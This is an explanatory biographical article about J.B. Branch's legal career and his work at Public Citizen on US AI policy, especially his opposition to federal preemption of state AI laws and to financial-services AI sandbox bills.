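# J.B. Branch: legal career and work on technology policy at Public Citizen

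## Who is J.B. Branch, and what is his job at Public Citizen?

Joshua "J.B." Branch is an American lawyer and former teacher who directs federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) at Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group. He first spoke for the group in 2025 as its Big Tech Accountability Advocate, and has regularly opposed attempts in Congress and the White House to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. He made that case most fully in written testimony to the House Committee on Financial Services on 10 December 2025. Most of the public information about his career comes from short biographies that he or his employers supplied. His dated testimony, letters and press statements are more reliable evidence of the work he does.

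### Public Citizen and Congress Watch

Ralph Nader, the consumer-rights campaigner, founded Public Citizen as a nonprofit in 1971. In *From Principles to Policy*, his testimony to the House committee, Branch (2025) said it had more than one million members and supporters. *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections*, Public Citizen's statement to another congressional hearing, puts the figure at more than 500,000. Both numbers come from the organisation itself, and "supporters" can be defined loosely.

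Technology is only a small part of Public Citizen's work. The group has separate teams for access to medicines, climate and energy, trade agreements, health research and litigation, and a Texas office. Branch works in Congress Watch, the division that lobbies Congress, alongside people who work on Medicare or workplace safety. Joshua Miller directs the division, and according to Public Citizen's *Staff* list, his team covers health care, the federal budget, financial regulation, AI and government accountability.

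Branch shares Public Citizen's AI work with several colleagues. He handles federal policy, while Ilana Beller, Director of State AI Governance and Technology in the president's office, works with Republican and Democratic state legislators. Public Citizen credits her with a direct part in passing more than 45 state AI laws. Their work is closely tied because a single act of Congress could undo much of what Beller has helped to pass. Other colleagues cover military AI, the electricity demand of data centres and corporate political spending, and staff sometimes write together. *Trump Administration's Reckless AI Agenda*, signed by Beller, Branch and three colleagues, attacked the administration's executive actions on AI and included a petition to Congress.

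Public Citizen also joined three other nonprofits in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in November 2026 (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026). Branch's job, though, is mostly to persuade people rather than to litigate.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Federal preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so when Congress legislates within its powers, it can displace state rules on the same subject. Congress can state this expressly in the statute, or courts can find that a state rule conflicts with the federal one and has to give way.

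Congress decides how far federal law displaces state law. A federal floor sets minimum protections that companies must meet everywhere, and any state may require more. A ceiling forbids states from going further than the federal rule.

Suppose Congress required every chatbot to disclose that it is a machine, and one state also banned chatbots from holding romantic conversations with children. A company operating in that state would have to obey both laws if the federal law were a floor, but only the disclosure rule if it were a ceiling, because a ceiling would override the state's ban.

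Branch supports federal AI law. He asked the committee for "a strong federal floor of protection" that would leave states free to respond to new harms. He objected to the Republican proposals of 2025, which he said used preemption "not as a floor for protection, but as a ceiling for accountability".

The first proposal he fought, the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, doesn't fit neatly into either model. It would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for a period of years, when Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law to replace them.

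### What the advocate does

Others held the post of Big Tech Accountability Advocate before Branch. Jane Chung held it after starting her career at Facebook and later working on Elizabeth Warren's presidential campaign, according to Tech Policy Press' *Jane Chung* biography. Cheyenne Hunt-Majer, a lawyer, also held the post and described her working day in Public Citizen's *Get to Know Cheyenne Hunt-Majer* (2022).

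Hunt-Majer would start with the day's technology news and look for an angle others had missed. After Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, revealed what the company knew about harmful content on its service, most campaigners pressed the Federal Trade Commission to act. Hunt-Majer instead worked on a bill to let Facebook's shareholders dismiss Mark Zuckerberg. She also made several TikTok videos a week. She said staff could choose their own projects within their portfolio. That suggests the job is loosely defined and each holder has been able to shape it. Under Branch, AI has become a much larger part of the job.

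Testifying before Congress is the most visible part of Branch's job. Witnesses at a congressional committee hearing also submit written testimony for the record. Branch's written testimony covered six subjects, from state AI laws to a possible AI investment bubble. He addressed it to the committee's Republican chairman, French Hill, and its senior Democrat, Maxine Waters.

An organisation that does not testify at a hearing can still submit a written statement for the record, as Public Citizen did on 21 May 2025. Its statement called the plan to preempt state AI laws "a permission slip for unchecked harm" (Public Citizen, 2025). Such statements seldom change a vote by themselves, but they put an objection on file where committee staff and reporters can find it.

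Public Citizen sends letters and formal comments to the executive branch and to companies. In August 2025 a coalition asked the Office of Management and Budget, which sets operating and purchasing rules for federal agencies, to keep Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, out of government. On 28 October Public Citizen filed a comment with the White House science office, which was asking the public to identify federal rules that "hinder AI innovation". The next day it repeated the coalition's request about Grok. On 10 November it sent a letter demanding that OpenAI withdraw its video generator, Sora 2. Including press releases, the group published at least six items on AI in the two weeks ending that day. It issues much of this material under its own name, so Branch's personal share is hard to measure.

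In June 2025, Public Citizen, Accountable Tech and Americans for Responsible Innovation organised a petition against the moratorium, according to an Axios report excerpted on Accountable Tech's *In the News* page. Public Citizen also joined groups of technology workers, academic institutions and artists in signing a letter to the leaders of both parties in the House. The moratorium proposed at the time would have lasted ten years, and the signatories argued, The Hill reported, that even a company that deliberately designed a harmful algorithm would not be held accountable.

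Public Citizen's research reports supply the figures for its other work. On 21 November 2025 it published *Robo-Trump*, a study of technology companies' political spending by its research director, Rick Claypool. Branch cited the study to the House committee less than three weeks later. He also drew on a 2023 report warning about generative AI, which Claypool wrote with Hunt-Majer, who by then was signing as Cheyenne Hunt.

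Branch also comments to the press, which is quick work and probably reaches the most people. The day after the Sora letter, Fortune (2025) quoted Branch on OpenAI "putting the pedal to the floor without regard for harms". The same article covered seven new lawsuits over ChatGPT. Public Citizen had no part in them, but Branch drew the parallel with Sora. Much of an advocate's press work consists of being ready to comment on stories that someone else started.

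### Three titles in about a year

The earliest dated Public Citizen statement in Branch's name appears to be a press release of 30 June 2025, *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'*. Two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz, had just cut the proposed moratorium from ten years to five and exempted some laws, including those protecting children. Branch replied that the exemptions were worthless because a general clause in the new text still barred enforcement of any state law that put an "undue" or "disproportionate" burden on AI systems, and a company could bring almost any consumer protection under that clause. The Senate removed the moratorium the next day by 99 votes to 1.

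So he was in the job by the end of June 2025, and probably had not been for long. Tech Policy Press' *J.B. Branch* biography was written while he was a student at the Harvard Kennedy School. In *Get to Know J.B. Branch* (2026), an interview for Public Citizen's members, he recalled going between classes to hear the group's co-president, Robert Weissman, speak at Harvard Law School about authoritarian governments and the Trump administration's resemblance to them. Public Citizen was hiring for the kind of role he wanted. If the talk was about Trump's second term, which began in January 2025, he must have joined in the first half of that year.

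Branch was still Big Tech Accountability Advocate when he testified on 10 December 2025. By the March/April 2026 issue of the members' newsletter, which carried the interview, he had become AI Governance and Technology Policy Counsel. The interviewer addressed him by the old title, so either the change was recent or Public Citizen used the titles loosely.

Branch received his third title in the summer of 2026. By 30 July, Public Citizen was quoting him as Director of Federal AI Governance, in a statement urging Congress to question OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a security incident. His full title, Director of Federal AI Governance and Technology Policy, appeared in August in his biography on the website of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and in Common Dreams, a progressive news site. He still held that title at the start of December 2026.

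His assignment seems to have changed much less than his title. His biographies as advocate (Lawfare's *J.B. Branch* entry), counsel (the Federation of American Scientists' *J.B. Branch* profile) and director (Public Citizen's staff list) list the same five areas in nearly the same words: AI accountability, data privacy, the safety of technology products, platform oversight and child online safety. His latest title adds the word "federal", which distinguishes his work from Beller's.

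The five areas overlap a good deal. AI accountability roughly means who is responsible when an AI system does harm. Data privacy covers what companies may collect about people and how they may use it. In the Public Citizen interview, Branch gave the example of using personal data to manipulate what people pay for groceries, flights and hotels. Product safety concerns what a company should have to check before release, which was the issue in the dispute over Sora. Platform oversight deals with social networks and similar services, and child online safety is a concern in all the other areas.

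### Outside Public Citizen

According to his Federation of American Scientists profile, Branch has advised state and federal officials, including governors and the White House, and foreign governments on AI and technology policy. He earlier advised the Department of Justice on the privacy risks of tracking devices and registries for autistic people. The profile gives no dates, bills or specific questions for his other advisory work, so it is unclear whether any of it went beyond a single briefing. His writing is easier to check. His biographies list pieces in *The Washington Post*, *Slate*, *Lawfare*, the *Yale Journal on Regulation* and Project Syndicate, among others.

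In 2026, while Branch was still counsel, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank with a selective membership, chose him as a term member. Its Stephen M. Kellen Term Member Program admits younger professionals for a fixed number of years. Membership brings recognition and professional contacts but is not a job. In Public Citizen's announcement, *J.B. Branch Selected for Council on Foreign Relations' Stephen M. Kellen Term*, Branch argued that AI was coming to shape international affairs as well as domestic policy. He also cited Public Citizen's finding that about one in four lobbyists in Washington now works on AI-related issues, which may partly explain why a consumer group wanted a director for the subject.

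Branch is listed in the *People* directory of the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's research centre on the internet and society. The directory includes faculty, staff, fellows, students and practitioners, but his entry does not say which he is. Berkman Klein Center's *BKC Welcomes 2026-27 Fellows* (2026) introduces fifteen new fellows, and he is not among them. He could still be a returning fellow, since the announcement does not name those.

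Branch is also writing a book on how major technology companies increasingly act as governing institutions in democratic life, according to his Berkman Klein Center biography, which gives no title or publisher. The book's claim is broader than anything in his job description because it treats the companies as holders of public power as well as sellers of risky products.

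## How did he come to technology policy from teaching and juvenile law?

Branch came to technology after working as a teacher, a children's rights lawyer and a criminal justice reformer. He then enrolled at Harvard Kennedy School, where he described himself as someone who "decided to switch careers years after being in the workforce". His later biographies give most prominence to two earlier projects that involved data: an expungement system in Louisiana and advice to the Justice Department about tracking devices. The details of both are harder to establish than those of his work on juvenile courts.

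### Miami, Seattle and Georgetown

Branch grew up in Lebanon, Pennsylvania, and graduated in 2013 from the Schreyer Honors College at Pennsylvania State University, where the political science department named him its Outstanding Student. He taught in Miami, then worked in Seattle for Democrats for Education Reform, a political organisation that supports charter schools and other changes to public education. There he analysed childcare legislation and met residents to discuss pending bills. These details come from an announcement by Juvenile Law Center, which hired him out of law school. The announcement omits the name of the school where he taught and the dates of both jobs.

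At Georgetown Law he was a Public Interest Law Scholar, a position for students planning public interest careers, and he graduated with honours. He also practised in Professor Kris Henning's Juvenile Justice Clinic. Students in law school clinics represent real clients under a professor's supervision, so he probably handled children's cases before he qualified.

None of his biographies gives the year of his law degree. He was working at Juvenile Law Center by August 2019, and a full-time law degree normally takes three years, so he probably started at Georgetown no later than 2016. That would leave at most three years for Miami and Seattle together.

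### Juvenile court fees in Maryland

Branch was the seventeenth Zubrow Fellow at Juvenile Law Center, a Philadelphia nonprofit law firm for children founded in 1975. The fellowship gives a new lawyer two years of litigation, legislative work, training and policy work, on subjects from foster care to children in custody.

His main project was a campaign to stop Maryland's juvenile courts from charging children and their families money. In August 2019 the National Juvenile Justice Network, an association of reform groups, chose him for its Youth Justice Leadership Institute, a year-long programme that trains advocates of colour. According to Juvenile Law Center (2019), the campaign was his institute project, and Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy active in criminal justice, partly funded it.

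Maryland law at the time let a juvenile court fine a child for some minor violations, up to $25 the first time and up to $100 after that. The court could also charge "reasonable court costs" to the child or the parents, make them pay for a court-appointed lawyer, and order parents to contribute to the child's support. The statute set no fixed limit on these other charges.

In *Juvenile Fines and Fees Undermine the Entire Notion of Family*, an article for The Root, a Black news and opinion site, Branch described watching a Maryland judge decide that a boy could pay because his mother worked at a supermarket and his stepfather at the post office. The judge did not ask about rent or other bills, and the discussion took less than a minute. Branch also cited Alameda County, California, where the average charge was $2,000, which he called two months' pay for a single parent on the federal minimum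 wage. At $7.25 an hour, it is about seven weeks of full-time work before tax.

Families who can't pay the fees may end up with a civil judgment against them, and the child may spend longer in detention or find it harder to clear a record later. Branch also wrote that the fees can drive away the adults a child depends on. In Alabama he interviewed a woman who had gone to court for a teenage neighbour because the teenager's mother could not miss work. The woman signed paperwork there that made her liable for the teenager's costs. According to Branch, more than one grandparent had considered giving up legal custody to escape the fees.

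These are an advocate's examples of how the harm can happen. They don't show how often it happened in Maryland, and Branch acknowledged that some places keep poor data on what they charge.

The first attempt to change the law failed in committee in 2019. Juvenile Law Center had backed it in *MD. Bills Would Eliminate Burdensome Juvenile Justice Fines and Fees*, mainly because it would have stopped courts from charging poor families for public defenders. The Supreme Court had held in 1967 that children have a right to a lawyer, and the group thought it made little sense to charge them for one.

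Delegate Erek Barron tried again with House Bill 36 in the 2020 session. It nearly failed too, because the pandemic was about to close the legislature early. The House Judiciary Committee released the bill on 13 March. The House passed it 109 to 21 the next day, and the Senate passed it 33 to 12 on 17 March, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Juvenile Proceedings* (2020) record. Governor Larry Hogan, a Republican, neither signed nor vetoed it, and it became law in May.

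Since 1 October 2020, the Maryland General Assembly's act has barred courts from ordering a child, parent, guardian or custodian to pay fines, fees, costs or support in these juvenile proceedings. The act also made old balances uncollectable and cancelled the parts of court judgments that had imposed them. An Arnold Ventures manager called it the most comprehensive repeal of its kind in the country, largely because of that debt relief.

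Branch clearly worked on this successful campaign, but how much he contributed is unclear, and the evidence doesn't support saying he led it. Arnold Ventures' *New Laws Make Maryland a National Leader in Eliminating Fees and Fines* credits the final push to two Maryland groups, CLIA Youth and Advocates for Children and Youth, and to the Baltimore high school students who joined them in lobbying and calling legislators. It does not mention Branch, although Arnold Ventures had supported his project. His colleague Marcia Hopkins gave Juvenile Law Center's testimony for the bill in January 2020 (Hopkins, 2020, *Testimony IN SUPPORT of HB 36*).

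### Automated expungement in Louisiana

Expungement removes a criminal record from public view. In Louisiana, a person normally has to petition for it, and several agencies review the petition before a judge signs the order. The process costs $550 for each arrest incident unless the applicant qualifies for a waiver, according to *Louisiana has waited three years for computer update* (2026), a report by the New Orleans news organisation The Lens. Even after a judge agrees, the record can keep appearing in background checks for six months to a year.

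Many people who qualify never apply. The R Street Institute (2020), a free-market think tank that wanted Louisiana to automate the process, reported that 6.5% do. That number seems to come from research in Michigan, so it is only a rough guide to Louisiana. The institute said people don't apply because they lack money, knowledge or access.

In 2023, the Louisiana Legislature passed a law to automate most of the work of expunging records. The Legislature's *Automated expungement of qualifying records* sets out the process. The state's Bureau of Criminal Identification and Information, which keeps the police database of criminal histories, first looks for records that contain a final outcome and a case number from the state Supreme Court's case management system. Without that number, the software can't reliably match an arrest in the police database to a court case.

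The bureau then applies the ordinary eligibility rules, which cover arrests that did not end in conviction and both misdemeanour and felony convictions. Automation does not make more offences eligible, and some serious violent crimes stay on the record permanently. Loyola University New Orleans' *Eligibility* (2023), a manual for volunteer lawyers, says the legislature changes the rules nearly every year, so someone would have to keep the software up to date.

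A person still has to request automated expungement, using a form that asks for a name, date of birth, the last four digits of a Social Security number, an arrest date and a case number. The bureau has thirty days to expunge any eligible records and send them to the Supreme Court's system. The court system then has another thirty days to notify the clerks of the district courts, who check the records against their own files and mark them as expunged. The clerks also notify the district attorney, the sheriff and the agency that made the arrest. A clerk who can't find a matching record has thirty days to report the problem, and the bureau then learns that the automated expungement has failed for that record. The person can still file an ordinary petition.

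Much of the difficulty lies in matching records. The Louisiana State Police tell people filing ordinary petitions to use the date they were fingerprinted and the original charge, even if prosecutors later changed it. A court file could easily show another date or the later charge. The 2023 law covers records back to 2006 and gives people no right to damages if the system misses theirs.

None of this was operating by August 2026. The law depended on money in the 2025–26 state budget, and The Lens found that the state had still not paid for the technology the law needed. Officials had made some progress connecting court and police computers. But Sherie Thomas, who runs the Justice & Accountability Center of Louisiana, a group that helps people clear their records, said the project was "at a standstill". She expected the finished system to take about 90 days per case.

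So the usual description of Branch's role is misleading. Lawfare and Public Citizen's interviewer credit him with helping build Louisiana's automated expungement system. The Federation of American Scientists says he helped "create the infrastructure" for it, which is closer to what Louisiana has: a law and some partly connected databases.

The biographies do not name his employer on the project, give dates for his work, or specify whether he worked on the legislation, the procedures or the software. His Harvard profile refers only to helping "governors, district attorneys, and other elected officials" reform their justice systems, which could describe an outside adviser but does not mention Louisiana. The effort to pass the law began in 2019, while Branch was at Juvenile Law Center, and he could have joined the project before or after the vote in 2023.

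### Tracking devices and autism registries

Some people with autism wander away from home or school and come to harm before anyone finds them. A tracking device can help a family or the police locate them. Officers can learn from registries in advance that a resident has autism, which may help them search for the person or avoid misreading the person's behaviour.

Both give other people access to sensitive information. A device can continuously record where someone goes, and a registry may place a diagnosis in a police database. Consent is also a concern, since a parent or carer often makes the decision. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children's *Considering Locative Technology*, a guide for families and police, advises that the person who would wear the device should make the choice as far as possible. The Justice Department paid for work on the guide, according to the International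 Association of Chiefs of Police's *Considering Locative Technology in the Disability Community*.

Branch advised the department on these privacy questions, according to his biographies, which do not say when, what he recommended or who he was working for. He may have been working for The Arc, a national disability organisation whose undated page *Meet the Panel* lists a Josh Branch as Program Attorney for Disability and Justice Initiatives. The Arc's criminal justice centre helps to train local agencies that receive federal grants to prevent wandering, according to the department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, so a lawyer in that post could well have advised on tracking devices. The two are probably the same man, since Branch's Berkman Klein Center biography also mentions past roles in disability rights, but neither source makes the connection.

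### Harvard and the move to Public Citizen

Branch also held a legal fellowship at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit in Washington, where he promoted AI policies consistent with democratic values. This seems to be his first position devoted to AI. He held it before joining Public Citizen, but his biographies don't include the year, so it could have led him to Harvard or overlapped with his time there.

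He took the mid-career master's in public administration at the Kennedy School, in the class of 2025. According to his student ambassador profile, he wanted to move into "race equity within technology", especially in AI and algorithms. This aim was narrower than the job he later took and followed more directly from his work on juvenile courts, in which he had argued that fees fell hardest on families of colour. Tech Policy Press described him in the same period as studying AI governance and technology policy. By then he was also describing his earlier work as advising officials and police on data privacy and civil rights.

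He held two fellowships at Harvard, as a Gleitsman Fellow at the Kennedy School's Center for Public Leadership and as a Harvard/MIT AI Safety Fellow. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. His biographies do not describe what he did in the AI safety programme.

Branch was still a student on 7 February 2025, when APSIA, an association of international affairs schools, published *Meet the Spring 2025 Graduate Student Ambassadors*. Less than five months later, he was speaking for Public Citizen.

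By Branch's own account, chance played a large part. After hearing Robert Weissman speak at Harvard, he thought, "That guy might be on to something", and he told Public Citizen that "the timing worked out" with the vacancy. This explains why he chose the organisation, but he seems to have decided to work on technology before he heard Weissman speak, since his Harvard profile gives that as his plan without mentioning Public Citizen.

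The interviewer also asked what he had learned from Louisiana about the stakes of automated decisions. Branch talked mostly about what a cleared record does for a person looking for a job, housing or a driver's licence. He said he had learned from the project that technology had uses well beyond social media and profit-driven platforms, and that "the real question is whether those in power care enough to make that happen." He did not mention that Louisiana had not yet funded the system.

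## Why does he oppose federal preemption of state AI laws?

Branch mainly objects that Congress has nothing to replace the state laws it would override. States have passed laws against particular harms from AI, but Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so he expects preemption to leave people with less protection than they have now.

### The case he took to Congress

He was already arguing this on 21 May 2025, when he signed *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Is Dangerous and Reckless*, Public Citizen's statement to a House subcommittee. (He had therefore joined Public Citizen by then, some weeks before the press release of 30 June.) He listed state laws that preemption would put at risk. Two-thirds of states had banned deepfake pornography, which uses AI to put real people into fake sexual images, and half had laws against deepfakes in elections. North Dakota required doctors, rather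 than automated tools, to make healthcare decisions. Kentucky had rules against AI discrimination by its state agencies.

Some members of the subcommittee had suggested that Congress could preempt these laws first and write a federal one later. Branch answered that there was no bill, timeline or plan for a federal law.

Branch was one of five witnesses at a House Financial Services Committee hearing on 10 December. The other four were executives of Google Cloud, Nasdaq, Zillow and the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks. The committee's Republican staff had planned the hearing around AI in finance and housing. None of the six measures on their list was a general preemption bill, but Branch put state laws first in his written testimony.

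He relied heavily on the history of social media. He told the committee that Congress had trusted the companies to regulate themselves, and that the results included algorithms that steered children towards content about self-harm and eating disorders. This is a good argument for regulating AI early but a weaker one for relying on the states, because Branch had acknowledged in May that they were also slow to respond to social media.

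He also rejected the claim that state laws hold back innovation. In May he pointed to OpenAI's valuation of $300 billion and Anthropic's of $61.5 billion. By September, when he wrote to a Senate subcommittee on Public Citizen's behalf, those valuations were more than $500 billion and $183 billion. He took this growth as proof that the industry was thriving under state regulation. But in December he told the House committee that AI valuations had far outpaced revenue and might be a bubble. If he was right, the valuations are poor evidence of how well the companies were coping with state law.

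### The polls and the money

In his testimony, Branch said that 97% of Americans want AI safety and security to be regulated, citing a September 2025 Gallup report. The figure shows very wide support for regulation, but not who people think should write the rules. Someone who wanted a single federal law to replace every state's could give the same answer.

He also told the committee that 72% of Americans prefer to slow down AI development and that 82% of voters don't trust technology executives to regulate themselves. Both figures come from an August 2023 article in The Hill, a date that appears only in his footnotes. Opinion may not have changed much since, but a 2023 poll can't measure the public's view of proposals made in 2025.

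In a 2026 opinion article, *AI needs rules -- and states cannot be forced to wait*, Branch wrote that more than 80% of Americans oppose federal efforts to block state AI protections, especially where children are concerned. He did not name the poll.

The $764.5 million in political spending that Branch cited comes from *Robo-Trump*, Public Citizen's own study of spending by large technology and electronics companies in 2024 and 2025. More than 75% went to Republicans. Branch told the committee that Elon Musk alone supplied 46% of the total, or about $352 million. If all of Musk's money went to Republicans, they received only a little over half of the remaining $413 million, roughly. Musk also had reasons to spend on the 2024 election that were unrelated to state AI laws. The study supports Branch's claim that the industry has a great deal of political money, but the totals can't show that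 the money produced the preemption proposals.

### Three attempts in 2025

Branch described the year's three attempts at preemption as a single Republican strategy, in which each failure led to a less democratic method.

The moratorium came first, and its sponsors kept rewriting it, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank. Under one version, states that regulated AI seemed to risk losing funding from the entire $42.5 billion federal broadband grant programme. The backlash led to the five-year compromise that Senator Blackburn co-sponsored and then abandoned shortly before the 99–1 vote.

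Branch read that vote as a rejection of the idea that AI companies should be shielded from state law. Blackburn's reasons were narrower. She said Congress couldn't block the states until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and online privacy, so she expected federal law to override the states eventually. She objected to overriding state laws with no replacement ready, which is close to Branch's main complaint but would not stop her from supporting a federal ceiling later.

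Republicans then tried to put similar language into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as essential to pass. Branch objected that they were using national security as cover to override state civil rights and child safety laws without a hearing or public debate. Public Citizen pointed out that social conservatives, parents' rights groups and medical professionals had joined Democrats and Republicans in opposing the moratorium. The language was out of the bill by early December, a week before Branch testified.

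By then a draft executive order had leaked. It would have directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court on the ground that they burden interstate commerce. Branch called the plan an "unprecedented, reckless and illegal misuse of executive power" and said that in effect it would invalidate state protections nationwide. That overstates what an order can do by itself, since a judge still has to decide that a state law is invalid. The more realistic danger was that the threat of a federal lawsuit could make a state back down.

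### The sandbox bills

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a product under relaxed rules while a regulator supervises. Branch accepts the idea if the test is narrow, temporary and closely watched. He told the committee that two bills then before Congress used the word "sandbox" for something much looser. French Hill, the committee's chairman, sponsored one of them, H.R. 4801.

The *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025), as Hill introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require each federal financial regulator to set up an AI Innovation Lab. A firm could apply to have a regulation waived or modified for an AI test. It would propose its own way of complying, an end date, limits on the size of the test and a plan for managing the risks. If the firm showed that its application more likely than not met the bill's standards, the agency would have to approve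 it.

Suppose a national bank wanted to test an AI system that decides on loans, and sought relief from a rule about how lenders explain refusals. It would need approval from both the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rule, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Until the test ended, the Comptroller's office could enforce the rule only as the bank's approved strategy set out, and the Bureau could enforce it only if that strategy provided for it.

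Branch told the committee that the bill barred all other financial regulators from enforcing a waived rule. He left out this exception and the need for joint approval. His underlying complaint still holds, because the firm drafts the terms on which the second agency's powers depend.

The deadlines also worried him. An agency would have 120 days to decide and could extend that once by another 120. If it still had not decided, the application would take effect automatically. Branch argued that understaffed agencies would end up approving applications by default, particularly after the Trump administration's layoffs. The bill sets no limit on how many applications an agency might receive at once, so a small office could easily fall behind, even though eight months is a reasonable time to review one.

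He also called the exemptions long-term, and the text supports this. A test would have to last at least a year, with no maximum, and agencies would write procedures for extending it. The agencies would send Congress annual reports that combine the results and don't name the firms, which Branch called "concealment". A committee couldn't tell from such a report which bank had tested what, or whether one firm was responsible for most of the problems.

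Under the bill, regulators could still act against fraud and "unsafe or unsound" practices, and they could ask a federal court to stop a test that put consumers in immediate danger or threatened financial markets. Branch thought they would act too late, because the damage is done by the time anyone can prove fraud. He did not discuss the clause on unsafe or unsound practices, which covers more than fraud. But supervisors use that power mainly to keep banks solvent, so it might not help a customer if an AI system wrongly refused them a loan.

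The National Association of Consumer Advocates (2026) raised a problem with the bill that Branch had not. A firm would have to explain why its test posed no risk to the financial system or national security, but not why it posed no risk to consumers. The bill lists consumer protection only as one of several benefits a firm could claim, so a lender could qualify by widening access to credit instead.

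Branch is less convincing when he links H.R. 4801 to preemption. He listed "Strip state authority through preemption" among the ideas the two sandbox bills shared. But H.R. 4801 as introduced would let firms seek relief from federal financial regulations, and it contains no clause overriding state law. He also presented the bill as part of a Republican campaign, though its sponsors included four Democrats: Ritchie Torres and Josh Gottheimer in the House, and Andy Kim and Martin Heinrich in the Senate, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *Chairman Hill Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Promote Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*.

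The charge better fits his account of the other bill, Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which would cover AI companies generally. According to Branch, it would allow sweeping waivers of federal law, override state protections, and give approval power to an office that can't enforce anything. A missed deadline would again count as approval. He thought the bill treated AI systems as safe and left the public to find out if they weren't.

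### The replies

Zillow's Nicholas Stevens gave the committee the most concrete argument for national rules. He said that if regulation were very fragmented, the same digital assistant might differ from place to place in what it could display, what it had to confirm before acting, and whether it could finish a task. This could be a real nuisance for Zillow and its customers, because people often look for homes across state lines. He wanted a national framework with "strong, predictable protections", according to *Capitol Hill Confronts AI’s Growing Grip on Financial Services*, a report by the payments-industry news site PYMNTS.

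Branch argued in his 2026 article that large companies build to the strictest major state standard, usually California's, and use it everywhere instead of building fifty versions of a product. He wrote that many did this after California passed its privacy law.

Following the strictest state's law everywhere works when one state only asks for more than another. It doesn't work when two states' requirements conflict, and a small company has fewer lawyers to work out which ones do. Branch's examples were all large companies (Nvidia, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon). His answer also gives supporters of preemption an argument, because if companies follow California's law everywhere, California's legislature is setting policy for people who can't vote for it.

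Other supporters of preemption have asked for it only as a temporary measure. In Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition of groups asked Congress to override certain state AI laws while it developed a lasting national framework. Congress does not have a good record of finishing such work. In May 2025, Branch objected to this same sequence, in which state laws are removed first and federal ones follow at some unspecified time.

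Hill and Branch drew opposite lessons from the history of the internet. Hill told the hearing that Congress had managed the uncertainties of the 1990s and should see AI as "an opportunity, not a threat". He wanted to find gaps and obstacles in existing rules so that they would not hold back innovation unnecessarily. Branch concluded from the years after the 1990s that waiting to regulate had done damage. Both can be right, since light regulation helped internet companies grow but also left Congress with few tools when social media began to cause harm.

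The American Fintech Council (2025), a trade association for financial technology companies and banks, defended H.R. 4801 as supervised innovation that would let regulators and firms learn about AI together. Reisman (2025), testifying at an earlier House hearing, noted that Britain, Singapore and several US states had already set up technology sandboxes. There is a good case for this, because regulators should write better rules after watching an AI lending system at work than after only reading about it.

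However, the argument about learning does not depend on the features Branch disliked most. An automatic approval means the regulator has not finished studying the application, and reports without names make it harder for others to learn from a failure. PYMNTS does not report anyone putting the supporters' arguments to Branch directly at the hearing, so his reply to them has to come from his writing.

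### What happened next

Trump signed the executive order on 11 December, the day after the hearing. The order also committed the administration to recommending a uniform federal framework that would preempt state and local AI laws, according to AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation*.

The first big test came in Colorado, whose AI Act was on Branch's list of state laws worth protecting. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes how quickly enforcement stopped. Musk's company xAI sued to block the act on 9 April 2026. Two weeks later, the Justice Department's new AI Litigation Task Force joined the case against the state, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. A court fully blocked enforcement three days later. State legislators then advanced a narrower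 replacement.

Branch had warned that the administration would use lawsuits to get what Congress had refused to give it. The Colorado case is good evidence for that warning, although xAI brought the suit and the state agreed to the pause before the court acted.

The White House released its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence in March, according to Legis1, a news service that covers Congress. Responding for Public Citizen, Robert Weissman said the proposal would "effectively mean no U.S. regulation of AI at all", with one narrow exception, according to MLex's *'Disgraceful' Trump AI policy proposal would preempt state laws, Public Citizen says*.

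Branch himself responded to the next major proposal, *The Great American AI Act* (2026). This discussion draft, dated 2 June, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have stopped states from specifically regulating the development of AI models. In Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026), Branch called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". He complained that it relied on federal testing and oversight schemes that did not yet exist and would probably never pass a divided Congress.

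He also faulted the draft for not addressing housing discrimination, deepfakes or AI companions, which are real omissions from a federal AI law. But a ban on state rules about developing models is narrower than the 2025 moratorium, and a state law against distributing deepfake pornography, for example, might well survive it. Laws that require developers to design a chatbot differently would be harder cases, because a court could treat them as regulating development.

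H.R. 4801 advanced as opposition to it grew. By the day of Branch's testimony, 64 groups had written to the committee against the bill, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *AI sandbox bill would lead to lending discrimination* (2025). By May 2026, 90 groups, including Public Citizen, had signed the letter that Americans for Financial Reform published as *Oppose the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2026). The committee approved the bill on 13 May by 33 votes to 19, according to ACA International (2026), a trade association for debt collectors. An amended version went to the full U.S. House of Representatives on 24 June.

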